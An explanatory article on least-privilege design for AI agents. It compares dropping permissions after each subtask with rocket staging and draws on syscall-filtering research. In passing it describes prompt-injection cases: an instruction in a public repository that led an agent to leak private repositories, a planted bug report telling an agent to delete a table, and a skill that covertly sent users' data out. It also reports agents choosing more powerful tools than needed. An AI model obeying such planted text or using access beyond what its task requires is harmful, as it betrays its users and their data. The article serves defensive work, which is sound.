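# Dropping an AI agent's permissions after each subtask, compared with rocket staging

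## How rockets shed mass, and what an AI agent could shed

Staging means building a rocket in sections, each with its own engines and tanks, and discarding each section when its propellant runs out. Every rocket that has put a payload into orbit has used some form of it. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a multi-step task by calling tools, such as a program that edits files or one that sends email. It needs permissions to use these tools, and it commonly keeps all those permissions until the task is over. Security researchers have proposed that an agent should hold only the permissions its current work requires, which would mean giving up permissions after each subtask (a part of the task with its own goal and a recognisable end). This resembles staging in that something useful becomes a burden once its work is over.

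### The rocket equation

A rocket accelerates by throwing exhaust backwards. Each small quantity of exhaust leaves at roughly the same speed relative to the rocket and carries momentum away with it, and the rocket gains the same momentum in the other direction. The resulting gain in speed is the exhaust speed multiplied by the mass thrown out and divided by the mass still on board. A kilogram of exhaust therefore does little for a full rocket and a good deal for a nearly empty one. Adding up these gains over the whole burn gives a logarithm:

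delta-v = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Delta-v is the total change in speed a rocket can get from its propellant, and ln is the natural logarithm. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the formula in 1903. *Rockets & Launch Vehicles*, a textbook chapter from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, derives it from the engine's thrust and treats gravity and air resistance as losses to subtract afterwards.

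The final mass in the formula is the dry mass, meaning everything except propellant. It includes the tanks and engines as well as the payload, which is the only part the flight is meant to deliver. A 100-tonne rocket might have 88 tonnes of propellant, 10 tonnes of structure, 2 tonnes of payload and an exhaust speed of 3.3 km/s. If it flies as a single stage, it ends its burn at 12 tonnes, and the formula gives 3.3 × ln(100/12) = 7.0 km/s. Reaching low Earth orbit takes 9 to 10 km/s, including losses, so this rocket falls well short.

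Removing the payload hardly helps. Without it, the same rocket reaches 7.5 km/s, because it still carries 10 tonnes of structure at the end. *Rocket Performance* (2024), a set of University of Maryland lecture slides, puts the no-payload limit for a typical stage at about 8.7 km/s with kerosene and liquid oxygen, and about 11.1 km/s with liquid hydrogen. The hydrogen figure is why a single-stage rocket to orbit remains conceivable on paper, though nobody has flown one from Earth.

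The same 100-tonne rocket can instead be built in two stages. The first stage has 72 tonnes of propellant and 8 of structure, the second has 16 tonnes of propellant and 2 of structure, and the payload is still 2 tonnes.

| Burn | Starting mass | Final mass | Delta-v |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 100 t | 28 t | 4.2 km/s |
| Second stage, after discarding the first | 20 t | 4 t | 5.3 km/s |
| Second stage, with the first still attached | 28 t | 12 t | 2.8 km/s |

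If the rocket drops 8 tonnes before the second burn, the total is 9.5 km/s. If it keeps them, the total is 4.2 + 2.8 = 7.0 km/s, the same as for the single stage. The totals match because logarithms add, so burning from 100 tonnes to 28 and then from 28 to 12 adds the same speed as one burn from 100 to 12. Dividing the rocket therefore gains nothing by itself, and the extra 2.5 km/s comes entirely from not carrying those 8 tonnes through the second burn.

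It also matters how long the rocket carries a piece of structure. For the Gemini-Titan II, the two-stage rocket that launched NASA's Gemini capsules, the University of Maryland slides calculate the payload lost for each extra kilogram of dead mass. A kilogram added to the first stage costs 0.12 kg of payload. A kilogram added to the second stage, which rides to the end, costs a full kilogram. (In the worked example the first-stage figure is nearly the same, 0.11 kg.)

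### Why rockets stop at a few stages

If one separation is worth 2.5 km/s, it is natural to ask for more of them. *Rocket staging*, a set of online course notes, gives the formula for a rocket of N similar stages, "similar" meaning that every stage has the same exhaust speed, the same share of structure and the same size relative to what it carries. Write c for the exhaust speed, e for the structure's share of a stage (here 10/98) and p for the payload's share of the whole rocket (here 2/100):

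delta-v = c × N × ln(1 / (p^(1/N) × (1 − e) + e))

For the example rocket, the formula gives 7.0 km/s with one stage, 9.7 with two, 10.5 with three, 10.8 with four and 11.0 with five. The two-stage figure is slightly higher than the 9.5 above because the formula puts more of the mass, about 86 tonnes, in the first stage.

The series has a limit, which is a rocket that sheds its structure continuously, as though the tank wall burned away at the same rate as the propellant behind it. Of every 98 kg that leave this rocket, 88 kg are exhaust, which produces thrust, and 10 kg are structure, which falls off without producing any. Only the payload is left at the end. The rocket can reach at most 3.3 × (88/98) × ln(50), or 11.6 km/s. Shedding structure can therefore add at most 4.6 km/s over a single stage, and the first cut provides more than half of that.

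The formula also overstates the gain from adding further stages, because it assumes that structure makes up a constant share of a stage's mass. Each new stage needs its own engine, a section joining it to the next stage and a mechanism to separate them. The Maryland slides fit a curve to existing stages that shows structure taking up a larger share of smaller ones, about 20% of a 2-tonne stage compared with about 7% of an 80-tonne stage. At some point the added hardware reduces the rocket's final speed by more than discarding mass increases it.

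Each separation can also fail. SpaceX's *Falcon User's Guide* cites a 2001 Aerospace Corporation study that attributed 91% of known launch failures in the previous two decades to engines, avionics (the onboard electronics) or stage separation. The figure combines these causes, so it doesn't give a failure rate for separation alone, but each extra stage adds another engine that must light and another joint that must open. Rockets with five stages have flown, but few have more than three.

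### What an agent carries

An agent works in a loop. The language model reads the task and whatever it has gathered so far, then picks a tool and its inputs. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads at the next step. Agents now reach many tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for finding and calling them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that these tools mostly act on systems whose access controls were designed for human users and ordinary software.

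A permission is the ability to perform one kind of action on one resource, regardless of what grants it. Reading a code repository is one permission, and writing to it is another. A credential is a secret or token that proves a permission to the system that holds the resource. A single credential often proves many permissions, which causes much of the trouble with agents. A grant is the act of giving a permission for a stated purpose and period.

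Parkinson and colleagues use the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. Suppose the user logs it in with an older type of access token. The assistant can then use roughly 40 tools on every repository the user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. Everything else the token allows is like a rocket's empty tank, at least for now. The user's next request may be to repair a failing build, which needs write access, and the one after that may concern a different repository.

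Unused permissions do no harm until something causes the agent to use them. The usual worry is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page both as text, and it can mistake the second for the first. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes them by role. A retrieved document may supply facts for a report, but it has no authority to approve sending the report to somebody new. Nothing in the text enforces that distinction. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token limited to reading the one public repository would have stopped the attack, however the model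 interpreted the instruction.

That attack worked because the agent had access to private data, read untrusted content, and could send information out. Removing any one of these would have stopped the theft. The danger of a permission therefore depends partly on what else the agent holds at the same time, so a list that rates each permission separately will miss some of the danger.

An agent can go wrong without an attacker, by misreading its task or pursuing it by means its user would have forbidden. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. Six of the agents picked a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. The tests didn't measure whether these choices caused damage, but they suggest that agents use spare permissions when they have them, which is reason enough not to rely on agents to restrain themselves.

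The attack surface is everything an attacker who influences the agent could make it do or reach. It covers both kinds of trouble, because an agent that goes wrong by itself can reach just as far. Parkinson and colleagues define a similar concept, "effective authority", as every operation on every resource that the agent can cause to happen, whether directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. The indirect part is easy to overlook. For example, an agent without permission to publish software can still do so if it can run commands on a machine where somebody has left a publishing token.

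### Why agents get everything at the start

The basic difficulty is that nobody knows at the outset what the task will require. According to Zhou and Zhang, a user states a goal and the agent works out the operations as it goes, often discovering that it needs a file or service only after seeing an earlier result. This is less of a problem with ordinary software, because its programmers have fixed in advance which parts call which. Two routes to the same goal may also need different permissions. An agent preparing a report can process the records locally or send them to an outside service, which amounts to disclosing them. If the agent is given enough permissions for every route, it will have some that it doesn't need for the route it takes.

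Commercial pressure pushes the same way, because agents are valuable for their flexibility. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this tempts developers to hand over a broad set of tools and credentials when the agent starts up. Developers could instead grant few permissions and make the agent ask for more, but that shifts work to the user, who wants the task finished. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That rate could come from a well-behaved agent or from inattentive users.

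Broad permissions tend to stay in place once granted, because nobody complains about unused access. In one vendor's analysis of accounts across several cloud providers, which Parkinson and colleagues also cite, the accounts used 1% of their permissions. A separate study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. These figures cover conventional accounts and scripts, so they are not evidence about agents themselves, but agents inherit the habits and systems they describe.

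### Least privilege

The standard answer to excess permissions is the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. A secondary reason was that it leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody suspects misuse. They compared the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know". They also thought that arrangements for changing access while a system is in use mattered at least as much as the initial settings, which bears directly on dropping an agent's permissions after each subtask.

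Operating systems partly adopted the principle. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes two of the mechanisms. On Unix systems, commands such as "sudo" let a user with limited permissions gain more for a specific job without keeping the extra ones permanently. On phones, an app declares the permissions it requests, and the user has to agree before it can use, say, the camera. The paper finds that current agents have only limited versions of such controls. For example, the agent IronClaw governs its tools with four coarse permissions.

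Companies mostly settled for a looser approach, giving each employee the permissions of a role, such as accountant or database administrator. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to the impracticality of setting up a person's access afresh for every task. The paper argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, which software can read to compute the matching permissions when someone assigns the work. Even a very clever agent cannot misuse credentials it never receives.

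The last point is sound within limits, but the step before it is more doubtful because it assumes that the text of a task determines what the task will need. Zhou and Zhang's observation about unfinished plans is evidence against that assumption. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that it can be unclear how to divide a task into permissions, and that a manipulated prompt may request broader permissions than the user intended. If the opening text doesn't reliably show what the task will need, the permissions have to change while the agent works. Some recent systems do this by filtering the available tools at each step.

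How much effort to put into dropping permissions may depend on the stakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, easily reversed work, and permissions that vary with risk only in critical settings such as healthcare. It still proposes continuous checks and automated revocation, which stops a permission from working at or before the end of its period.

The broadest endorsement so far is the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes that May. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents lists ten principles and puts least privilege first. Under this principle, an agent should have only the capabilities its current task and context require, and this scope should adjust as the task evolves. Any widening should require explicit authorisation rather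 than follow from what the agent received at deployment. The report advises developers to attach permissions to the current task instead of to the agent's lasting identity. It acknowledges that least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation, but treats it as a baseline requirement for agent security. The principle does not specify when a permission should end or what should end it.

### The proposed correspondence

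Rocket staging suggests ending each permission when the subtask that needed it is complete. This requires a monitor, which is software between the agent and its tools that grants, checks and revokes permissions. It also requires a closing event, which is an observed fact, such as a passed test, that ends the permission.

| Rocket | Agent |
|---|---|
| Empty stage | Permissions and credentials that only a finished subtask needed |
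| Propellant running out | Closing event |
| Separation | Revocation by the monitor |
| Payload | The result of the task, and whatever the remaining subtasks still need |
| Delta-v | Work completed for a given amount of exposure |

Exposure, in the last row, is each permission's severity weight multiplied by the number of steps the agent holds it, summed over all permissions. A permission adds more exposure the longer the agent holds it, much as an extra kilogram reduces the Titan's performance more the longer it stays aboard.

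Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database, update the code that reads them, and then answer bug reports from the public. The first subtask needs write access to the records. Its closing event might be a test confirming that every record arrived intact, after which the monitor revokes that access. Some hours later, the agent opens a bug report containing a hidden instruction to delete the customer table. If the agent had kept its write access for the whole task, it could still follow that instruction.

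## Listing an agent's permissions and measuring exposure

Measuring exposure requires listing the permissions an agent holds at each step and giving each one a weight. Making the list is most of the work, because an agent's settings usually show its tools, which are only part of what it can access.

### Taking the inventory

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for measuring how long agents keep permissions they no longer need, describes a permission by its tool, operation, resource and scope. An inventory entry such as "can use GitHub" is too broad to grant or revoke sensibly. The inventory should also name the credential behind each permission, because the monitor will often have to cancel that credential. The table below shows an inventory for an agent that reads complaints about a software fault, repairs the code, releases the repair and reports to the managers.

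| Subtask | Tool | Resource | Effect | Credential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read support tickets | Help-desk search | Customers' tickets | Reads private data | Help-desk token | 2 |
| Edit code | File editor | One repository | Changes code not yet in use | Repository token | 2 |
| Install packages and test | Command line | Test machine, public package sites | Runs code from outside | The test machine's own account | 2 |
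| Deploy | Release tool | Live servers | Changes the running product | Deployment key | 3 |
| Send a report | Email | Managers' addresses | Sends text to other people | Mail account | 2 |

Deciding how finely to divide permissions takes judgement. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) listed 15 permissions for office agents. Each had to match a credential that someone could issue, such as a Slack token or a database certificate, which ruled out vague entries like "internal search". Noyan also separated reading from writing where their risks differed, because reading mainly risks a leak, while writing lets an attacker impersonate someone or leave something behind for later. Some entries were still too coarse. "Database read" covers both harmless and sensitive tables, and "web request" covers both the company's own servers and any address on the public internet.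 Naming the resource in each entry avoids this problem.

Starting an inventory from the agent's credentials is safer than starting from its tools. For each credential, the person taking the inventory checks the system that issued it and lists every operation it allows, including those for which the agent currently has no tool. Some credentials are hard to find because they are stored inside a tool server, the program that offers tools to the agent. Parkinson and colleagues assume that such a server can use the full scope of any credential it holds, whatever its tools appear to do. Yu and colleagues suggest checking active tokens, the current state of the permission system, credentials passed on to the agent, and sessions still logged in.

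They also keep separate records of what someone has granted the agent, what it can reach and what it has used. Anything the agent can reach without a grant is hidden access, and anything it can reach but never uses is a candidate for removal. Their simulation contains no hidden access, so it doesn't indicate how much a real inventory would reveal.

Service accounts, which are logins for software instead of people, often give agents permissions they don't need. An agent run under an existing service account inherits all of that account's roles, including those meant for other programs. Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner, a stated purpose and roles limited to the resources it needs. Noyan proposes that an agent outside any department should have its own upper limit on permissions, as a department would. An agent may also start sub-agents to do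 parts of its work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that these can have their own credentials, so each sub-agent needs its own entries in the list of permissions.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve someone else's request to read it. A review of the agent's own data permissions can miss this power, so "approve access" belongs in the inventory as an effect, alongside reading and writing.

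Add-ons need the same scrutiny, because their descriptions can be a poor guide to their permissions. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, and found that 6,590 took actions beyond what a user's task allowed or required. One was described as a way to chart the user's hours of concentrated work, but its instructions also directed the agent to collect network settings and command history and send them to an outside Telegram account.

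Wu and colleagues also stress that the same action can be necessary for one request and excessive for another. Some tasks require emailing a report outside the company, but in others doing so would be a leak. No permission is excessive in itself, so the inventory has to record which subtask uses each permission.

### Choosing the weights

Noyan sorts permissions into three tiers weighted 3, 2 and 1, from those an agent should not get by default to those it may normally have. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a steeper scale, with 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or deciding who may do what. On that scale, removing a few read permissions cannot offset leaving one administrative permission in place. The order follows classes that platforms already publish, such as GitHub's roles from Read up to Admin, so there are fewer disputes about how to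 classify a permission.

The steeper scale excludes confidentiality by design. Reading a public web page and reading a medical file both weigh 1, and Parkinson and colleagues handle private data with a separate rule about combinations. In the inventory above, the support tickets instead get a 2 because they contain customers' details.

Confidentiality is hard to grade consistently. In Noyan's study, a language model labelled each office task as low, medium or high sensitivity, and a human reviewer independently graded a sample of 60. The two agreed on only 60% of the labels, and most disagreements involved "medium". They agreed 97% of the time on whether a task needed a particular permission, but many of those cases were easy ones where the answer was no. A more reliable method is probably to weight each permission by what it can do and add a yes-or-no mark for private data.

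The weights are a judgement, so whoever chooses them can make a system look better than it is. Yu and colleagues fixed theirs before looking at any results, and they use the unweighted counts as their main measure because readers can check those without accepting anyone's view of risk.

Some permissions should not depend on a weight. An agent that can publish a secret for only one step has very little exposure, but a leak takes seconds, so the agent may still do serious harm. Parkinson and colleagues would forbid any permission whose misuse can't be undone, or ask for approval each time it is used.

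### A 20-step example

With the list and the weights in hand, the calculation is short:

exposure = sum over all permissions of (weight × number of steps held)

Suppose the agent in the inventory takes 20 steps, and each subtask needs only its own permission. The table compares four schedules by how many steps the agent holds each permission.

| Permission (steps when needed) | Weight | Held throughout | All granted at the start, each dropped after last use | Each granted when needed, never dropped | Held only for its subtask |
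|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets (1–5) | 2 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Edit code (6–12) | 2 | 20 | 12 | 15 | 7 |
| Install and test (13–15) | 2 | 20 | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Deploy (16–17) | 3 | 20 | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| Send report (18–20) | 2 | 20 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| **Exposure** | | **220** | **155** | **107** | **42** |
| **Reduction** | | | **30%** | **51%** | **81%** |

Granting every permission at the start and dropping each one after its last use is the closest match to rocket staging. This cuts exposure by 30%, to 155. The deployment key accounts for 51 of that, because the agent holds it for 15 steps before it has anything to deploy. A rocket's first stage has to lift the upper stages, but the monitor can wait until step 16 to issue the agent's deployment key.

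Granting permissions late removes 113 from the total, all from steps before a permission's first use, while dropping them early removes 65, all from steps after its last use. These savings don't overlap, so doing both removes 178 and leaves 42. If a developer only has time to build one of them for a task like this, late granting is the better choice.

This result depends on the order of the subtasks. The two longest come first and the heaviest permission is needed near the end, so granting late avoids a long period of holding that permission before it is used. If the same subtasks ran in reverse order, dropping early would save 113 and granting late only 65.

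In 12 simulated workflows of four to seven steps, Yu and colleagues found that, on average, 13 units of exposure came before a permission's first use and 13 after its last. The split is even by design, because every step needs exactly one new permission and all permissions count equally. When they weighted permissions by severity, about 31 units came before first use and 25 after last use, which suggests that the more severe permissions tended to come later. It makes sense that an agent would usually look at things before changing them, but 12 invented workflows cannot show how common that is.

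The same simulation shows why the inventory should come before scheduling when to drop permissions. When the agent held every available permission throughout, the average excess was 117 units, 91 of which came from permissions the workflow never needed. That share depends on how many spare permissions the simulated system contained, but the developer can leave out any permission that no subtask uses instead of scheduling when to drop it.

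Yu and colleagues count only unneeded permissions, so on their measure the four schedules would score 178, 113, 65 and 0. A target of zero is convenient but can give false comfort, because an agent with a justified deployment key can still deploy the wrong thing. The formula used here counts those 42 units, and reducing them requires a narrower permission, such as access to one server instead of all of them, or a shorter period of use.

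Changing the weights affects the figures more than the ranking. On Parkinson and colleagues' scale, reading tickets would have a weight of 1, deployment might count as administering and have a weight of 9, and the other three permissions would have a weight of 3 each. The four schedules then total 380, 299, 143 and 62. Dropping early reduces exposure by 21%, granting late by 62%, and doing both by 84%.

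Exposure can be measured in steps or minutes. Steps are a reasonable unit for an agent's own mistakes, since each step is one decision by the model. Minutes are better for a stolen credential, because a thief can use it while the agent waits overnight for someone to approve a release. Yu and colleagues' formula accounts for such waits by giving each step a duration. With either unit, the count should continue past step 20 if the credentials still work after the task ends.

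### A sum instead of a logarithm

Exposure is the sum of each permission's contribution, so withdrawing the deployment key one step earlier reduces exposure by 3 units however many other permissions the agent holds. A developer can therefore consider each permission separately and begin with the largest contribution. Mass is harder to manage because of the logarithm in the rocket equation, which makes the value of removing a kilogram depend on the mass of everything else.

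The formula also has no term for the delays or risk of broken work that each permission change can add, which correspond to the weight of an extra engine in rocket staging. More frequent granting and dropping can therefore only lower the total, so those delays and risks have to be counted separately.

A plain sum is also misleading because some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart, as in the theft from private GitHub repositories. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is based on the three properties behind that attack: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and the ability to send information out. It broadens the second to include access to sensitive systems, and the third to include the ability to change things. It recommends that an agent working without supervision have at most two of the three in a session until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse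 prompt injection. An agent with all three needs a human to approve its actions, or some other reliable check.

Add-ons that are harmless individually can produce such combinations. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) combined 651 skills that had each passed an automated check into 211,575 pairs. In 22% of the pairs, the combined abilities matched a forbidden pattern, most often reading files together with sending data over the network. The patterns were deliberately broad, and human reviewers upheld only about one in five of a sample of matches. This suggests that roughly 4% of the pairs are truly risky, and checking one skill at a time would miss all of them.

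The simplest correction is to add a weight for each dangerous pair of permissions, multiplied by the number of steps the agent holds both. Suppose reading tickets and sending email together carry an extra weight of 4. Holding every permission throughout then adds 80 units, for a total of 300. Holding each permission only for its own subtask adds nothing, because the agent never has both at once.

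That zero is too low, because dropping a permission doesn't erase what the agent learned while it had it. The agent read the tickets in steps 1 to 5, and the customers' details may still be in the text the model reads when it gains access to email at step 18. Counting the pair for steps 18 to 20 raises the total from 42 to 54. Parkinson and colleagues account for this in their proposal by treating such properties as "sticky", which means they last until the system discards everything the agent has read.

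Setting a separate weight for every pair of permissions soon becomes unmanageable, since even 15 permissions form 105 pairs. Parkinson and colleagues instead label each permission with whichever of Meta's three properties it has, and multiply the score of everything beyond the agent's basic permissions. The multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one property and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses any request that would add the third. This depends on correct labels, because the system allows the forbidden combination if someone wrongly labels a tool as having no outside connection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limits on combined permissions among the main unsolved problems in existing systems.

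### How much scoping removed in one evaluation

Noyan measured how much an agent's permissions can be reduced when they are matched to the task. A language model wrote 600 requests that employees might send to an office agent, across six departments of a fictional software company. In a separate pass, a model labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needed from a list of 15. A human reviewer also labelled a sample of 60 requests, and those labels agreed closely with the model's.

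Noyan's follow-up from September 2026, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, starts from an agent that receives all 15 permissions for every task. Four permissions have a weight of 3, eight have a weight of 2 and three have a weight of 1, for a total of 31. Role limits, which allow an agent only what its department might ever need, removed an average of 8.65 (27.9%) from this total. Noyan then added a classifier, a small language model that predicts which permissions a request needs, training it on 500 of the 600 requests and testing it on the other 100. Together, the role limits and the classifier removed 84.4% of the weighted total. Many companies already have role limits, so it may be fairer to say the classifier removed 78% of what those limits had left.

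These percentages also count wrongly removed permissions, so an agent with no permissions would score 100% even though it could do no work. The classifier alone removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of the tasks, and in 23% when role limits were added. The role limits raised the score from 84.2% to 84.4%, but that entire gain came from two tasks that lost a permission they needed.

Perfect scoping would have scored only slightly higher. The agent kept an average of 4.85 out of 31, and only about 0.5 of that was unnecessary, so a classifier that made no mistakes could have removed at most 86%. The number of tasks that still work is a better measure of quality. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable classifier should take necessary permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks while granting few unnecessary ones, and no setting achieved both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model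 working from six examples, took necessary permissions from only 11% of tasks at its standard setting, but it granted nearly twice as much unnecessary weight as the trained classifier.

The evaluation also tested rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. The rules had no effect when applied after the trained classifier, because no forbidden pair reached them. When Noyan removed the classifier and applied the rules to the role limits alone, they cut the weighted permissions of three departments by 12% to 14% and blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions, and the agent held both only because its department was allowed them. Noyan concludes that such rules should act when an agent tries to use the second permission after using the first, though the evaluation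 didn't test this.

All of this concerns whole tasks. In the 20-step example, a perfect task-level classifier would grant all five permissions at the start and keep them in place throughout, for an exposure of 220. Without the classifier, if the agent held permissions with a total weight of 31, its exposure would be 620. Choosing the right permissions for the task therefore removes 400 units, and timing them by subtask removes another 178. The classifier also reads only the opening request, so it misses needs that the agent discovers later.

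The evaluation also included no attacks, only 600 legitimate requests. The 84.4% therefore measures permissions removed rather than attacks prevented, and an attacker may need only one of the permissions that remain.

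## Choosing where one subtask ends and the next begins

The monitor can drop a permission at the end of a subtask only if somebody has decided where the subtask ends. That choice determines for how many steps the agent holds each permission, and whether it holds a dangerous one before or after reading text that an attacker may have written. The same choice arises in ordinary programs, many of which need a powerful privilege for one job and then run without it. Researchers have measured what such programs gain by giving up privileges, and the gain depends heavily on the order in which they do their work.

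### Programs that need their privileges late

On Linux, the administrator's account, root, can override almost every restriction. Linux also divides root's power into separate privileges, such as changing a file's owner or taking on another user's identity, and a program can permanently discard those it no longer needs. *PrivAnalyzer* (Criswell, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) measured how much discarding privileges helps in five programs: ping, which tests whether another computer responds; thttpd, a small web server; sshd, which handles remote logins; passwd, which changes passwords; and su, which runs commands as another user.

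A compiler first found the point after which each program could never use a given privilege again, and inserted an instruction there to discard it. The researchers then ran each program on one typical job and counted the instructions it executed with each set of privileges. Finally, they assumed that an attacker had taken control of the program, and used software to search possible sequences of actions for the damage each set of privileges allowed. The most serious damage was reading or writing the computer's memory through a device file, which exposes the data of every other program.

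Ping was safe throughout, and thttpd ran 90% of its instructions with no privileges at all. The other three programs hardly benefited. An attacker could have read and written the device file during the whole of sshd's run, 97% of passwd's and 88% of su's. (The detailed instruction counts for passwd actually add up to 99.8%.)

The compiler could not discard a privilege before its last use. Passwd and su both use privileges late in their runs, passwd to replace the password file and su to switch to the other user's identity. In sshd, some privileges belonged to code that can run at any moment in response to a signal, so the compiler never found a safe point to discard them.

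Criswell and colleagues then restructured passwd and su. The new su uses its privilege almost immediately to store the identity of the user it will switch to. Linux lets a program switch to a stored identity later without any privilege, so su can give up the power to become any user and keep only the power to become that one. For passwd, they also created a special user to own the password file and its folder, so the program no longer needed root's power over every file. They changed 36 lines of passwd's own code, 41 of su's and 83 of a library the two programs share. The vulnerable share of execution fell to 4% for passwd and 1% for su.

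The figure for su rests partly on an assumption. The search was inconclusive about the device file for 87% of the restructured program's execution, and the researchers counted that portion as safe because the search usually finds an attack quickly when one exists.

Both changes also apply to agents. Before the agent reads anything except its user's request, the monitor can exchange a general deployment key for one that releases a single product to a single server. A developer can also give the customer table its own account, so that the agent can change the table without controlling the whole database. Even if the agent needs the permission until the last step, the narrower version is much less dangerous to hold.

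### Servers that need less after start-up

A server is easier to divide. It reads its settings, opens network connections and starts helper processes, then answers clients' requests until it shuts down. Attackers usually reach it through those requests, after start-up is over. In *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction* (2020), Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues used this division to restrict system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. The version of Linux they used had 333 system calls.

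In this method, a developer names the function where the server begins to answer requests. Analysis software traces every function the server can still reach from there and lists the system calls those functions make. The program chooses the targets of some function calls only while running, so the software starts with a broad list of possible targets, then removes those that expect the wrong type of input and those that no reachable part of the program makes available. When the server reaches the named function, a filter blocks every system call that the software didn't list.

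The researchers compared this with a filter that allows whatever the server needs at any point while it runs. They tested both against 567 pieces of attack code, which they expanded to 1,726 variants by replacing system calls with others that do the same job.

| Server | Calls allowed by whole-life filter | Calls allowed after start-up | Variants blocked by whole-life filter | Variants blocked after start-up |
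|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | 104 | 97 | 923 | 1,249 |
| Apache | 105 | 79 | 1,097 | 1,466 |
| Lighttpd | 95 | 76 | 919 | 1,248 |
| Bind | 127 | 85 | 1,258 | 1,341 |
| Memcached | 99 | 84 | 1,258 | 1,319 |
| Redis | 90 | 82 | 1,165 | 1,307 |

The number of calls removed is a poor guide to the protection gained. Nginx lost only seven, but they included the calls for starting a process and running another program, and the start-up filter stopped 326 more variants. Bind lost 42 but stopped only 83 more, because its whole-life filter had already blocked the call for running another program. The researchers also tracked 17 calls that attack code often uses on each of the six servers, which made 102 pairs of call and server. The start-up filter removed the call in 53 of them, compared with 35 for the whole-life filter. It also closed off 13 known flaws in the Linux kernel that the whole-life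 filter left open on some or all of the servers.

Servers still need to read and write files, so neither filter did much against attacks that rely on files. Ghavamnia and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot run a command directly but can write a script into the folder of scheduled jobs, where the system's scheduler will run it. An agent can do something similar with its permission to edit code. If it adds a harmful line to the release script at step 8, withdrawing the permission at step 12 doesn't remove the line, and the release at step 16 runs it.

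### Finding the boundary

Ghavamnia and colleagues thought the boundary was relatively easy to pick by hand. But in *SysPart*, Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues (2023) found mistakes of the same kind in three of the six servers. In Bind, for example, the function that marked the start of serving eventually finishes, and the program moves on to clean-up code. That code makes a system call the filter has blocked, so the server stops abruptly. An agent's subtask can also have clean-up work, such as deleting temporary files or unlocking a table, and an agent that dropped its permissions at the moment of success would lose them before it could finish that work.

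SysPart finds the boundary automatically. It lists the loops in the program, runs the server on simple requests and picks the outermost loop where each thread (a separate line of execution) spends most of its time. Memcached has six such loops besides the main one. If SysPart missed one, its thread would go unfiltered, and an attacker confined to a filtered thread might get that thread to make the blocked call. SysPart allowed 8.33% more calls on average than the earlier method, mainly because it works without the program's source code.

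*PhaseSeed* (Palit, Ghavamnia and Polychronakis, 2025) improves the 2020 method's analysis. It lets the server finish starting up with its real settings before working out what the server can do next. If those settings turn compression off, the analysis can leave out compression code that nothing else uses. This filtered nine more security-critical calls across the test applications. A developer still marks the boundary, but the permissions after it depend on what happened during start-up.

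*SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these systems, divides the work of nine servers into four phases instead of two: start-up, waiting for a connection, serving a request and cleaning up. It compares filters that can only tighten from one phase to the next with filters fitted separately to each phase. The table gives the average reduction in allowed system calls, compared with one filter for the whole run.

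| Phase | Filters that only tighten | Filters fitted to each phase |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 0% | 35% |
| Waiting for a connection | 12% | 48% |
| Serving a request | 21% | 22% |
| Cleaning up | 76% | 76% |

Fitting a separate filter to each phase has the same effect as granting permissions late in the 20-step example. Almost all of its benefit comes in the first two phases, and the two approaches are about equal while the server handles a stranger's request. Out of 535 pieces of attack code, the filter for that phase still blocked an average of 98 more per server than a single filter did, and it protected better against 17 of 45 kernel flaws. The researchers built the filters by recording what each server did in its own test suite. Those tests covered 79% of the code on average, so a filter could refuse a legitimate but rare call.

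A server uses its most dangerous permissions first and then handles requests from strangers, but an agent often works in the opposite order. The agent in the 20-step example reads customers' tickets first and receives the deployment key at step 16. Granting the most dangerous permission late reduces exposure, but it also means that such an agent receives it after reading untrusted text.

### Deciding the steps before reading anything

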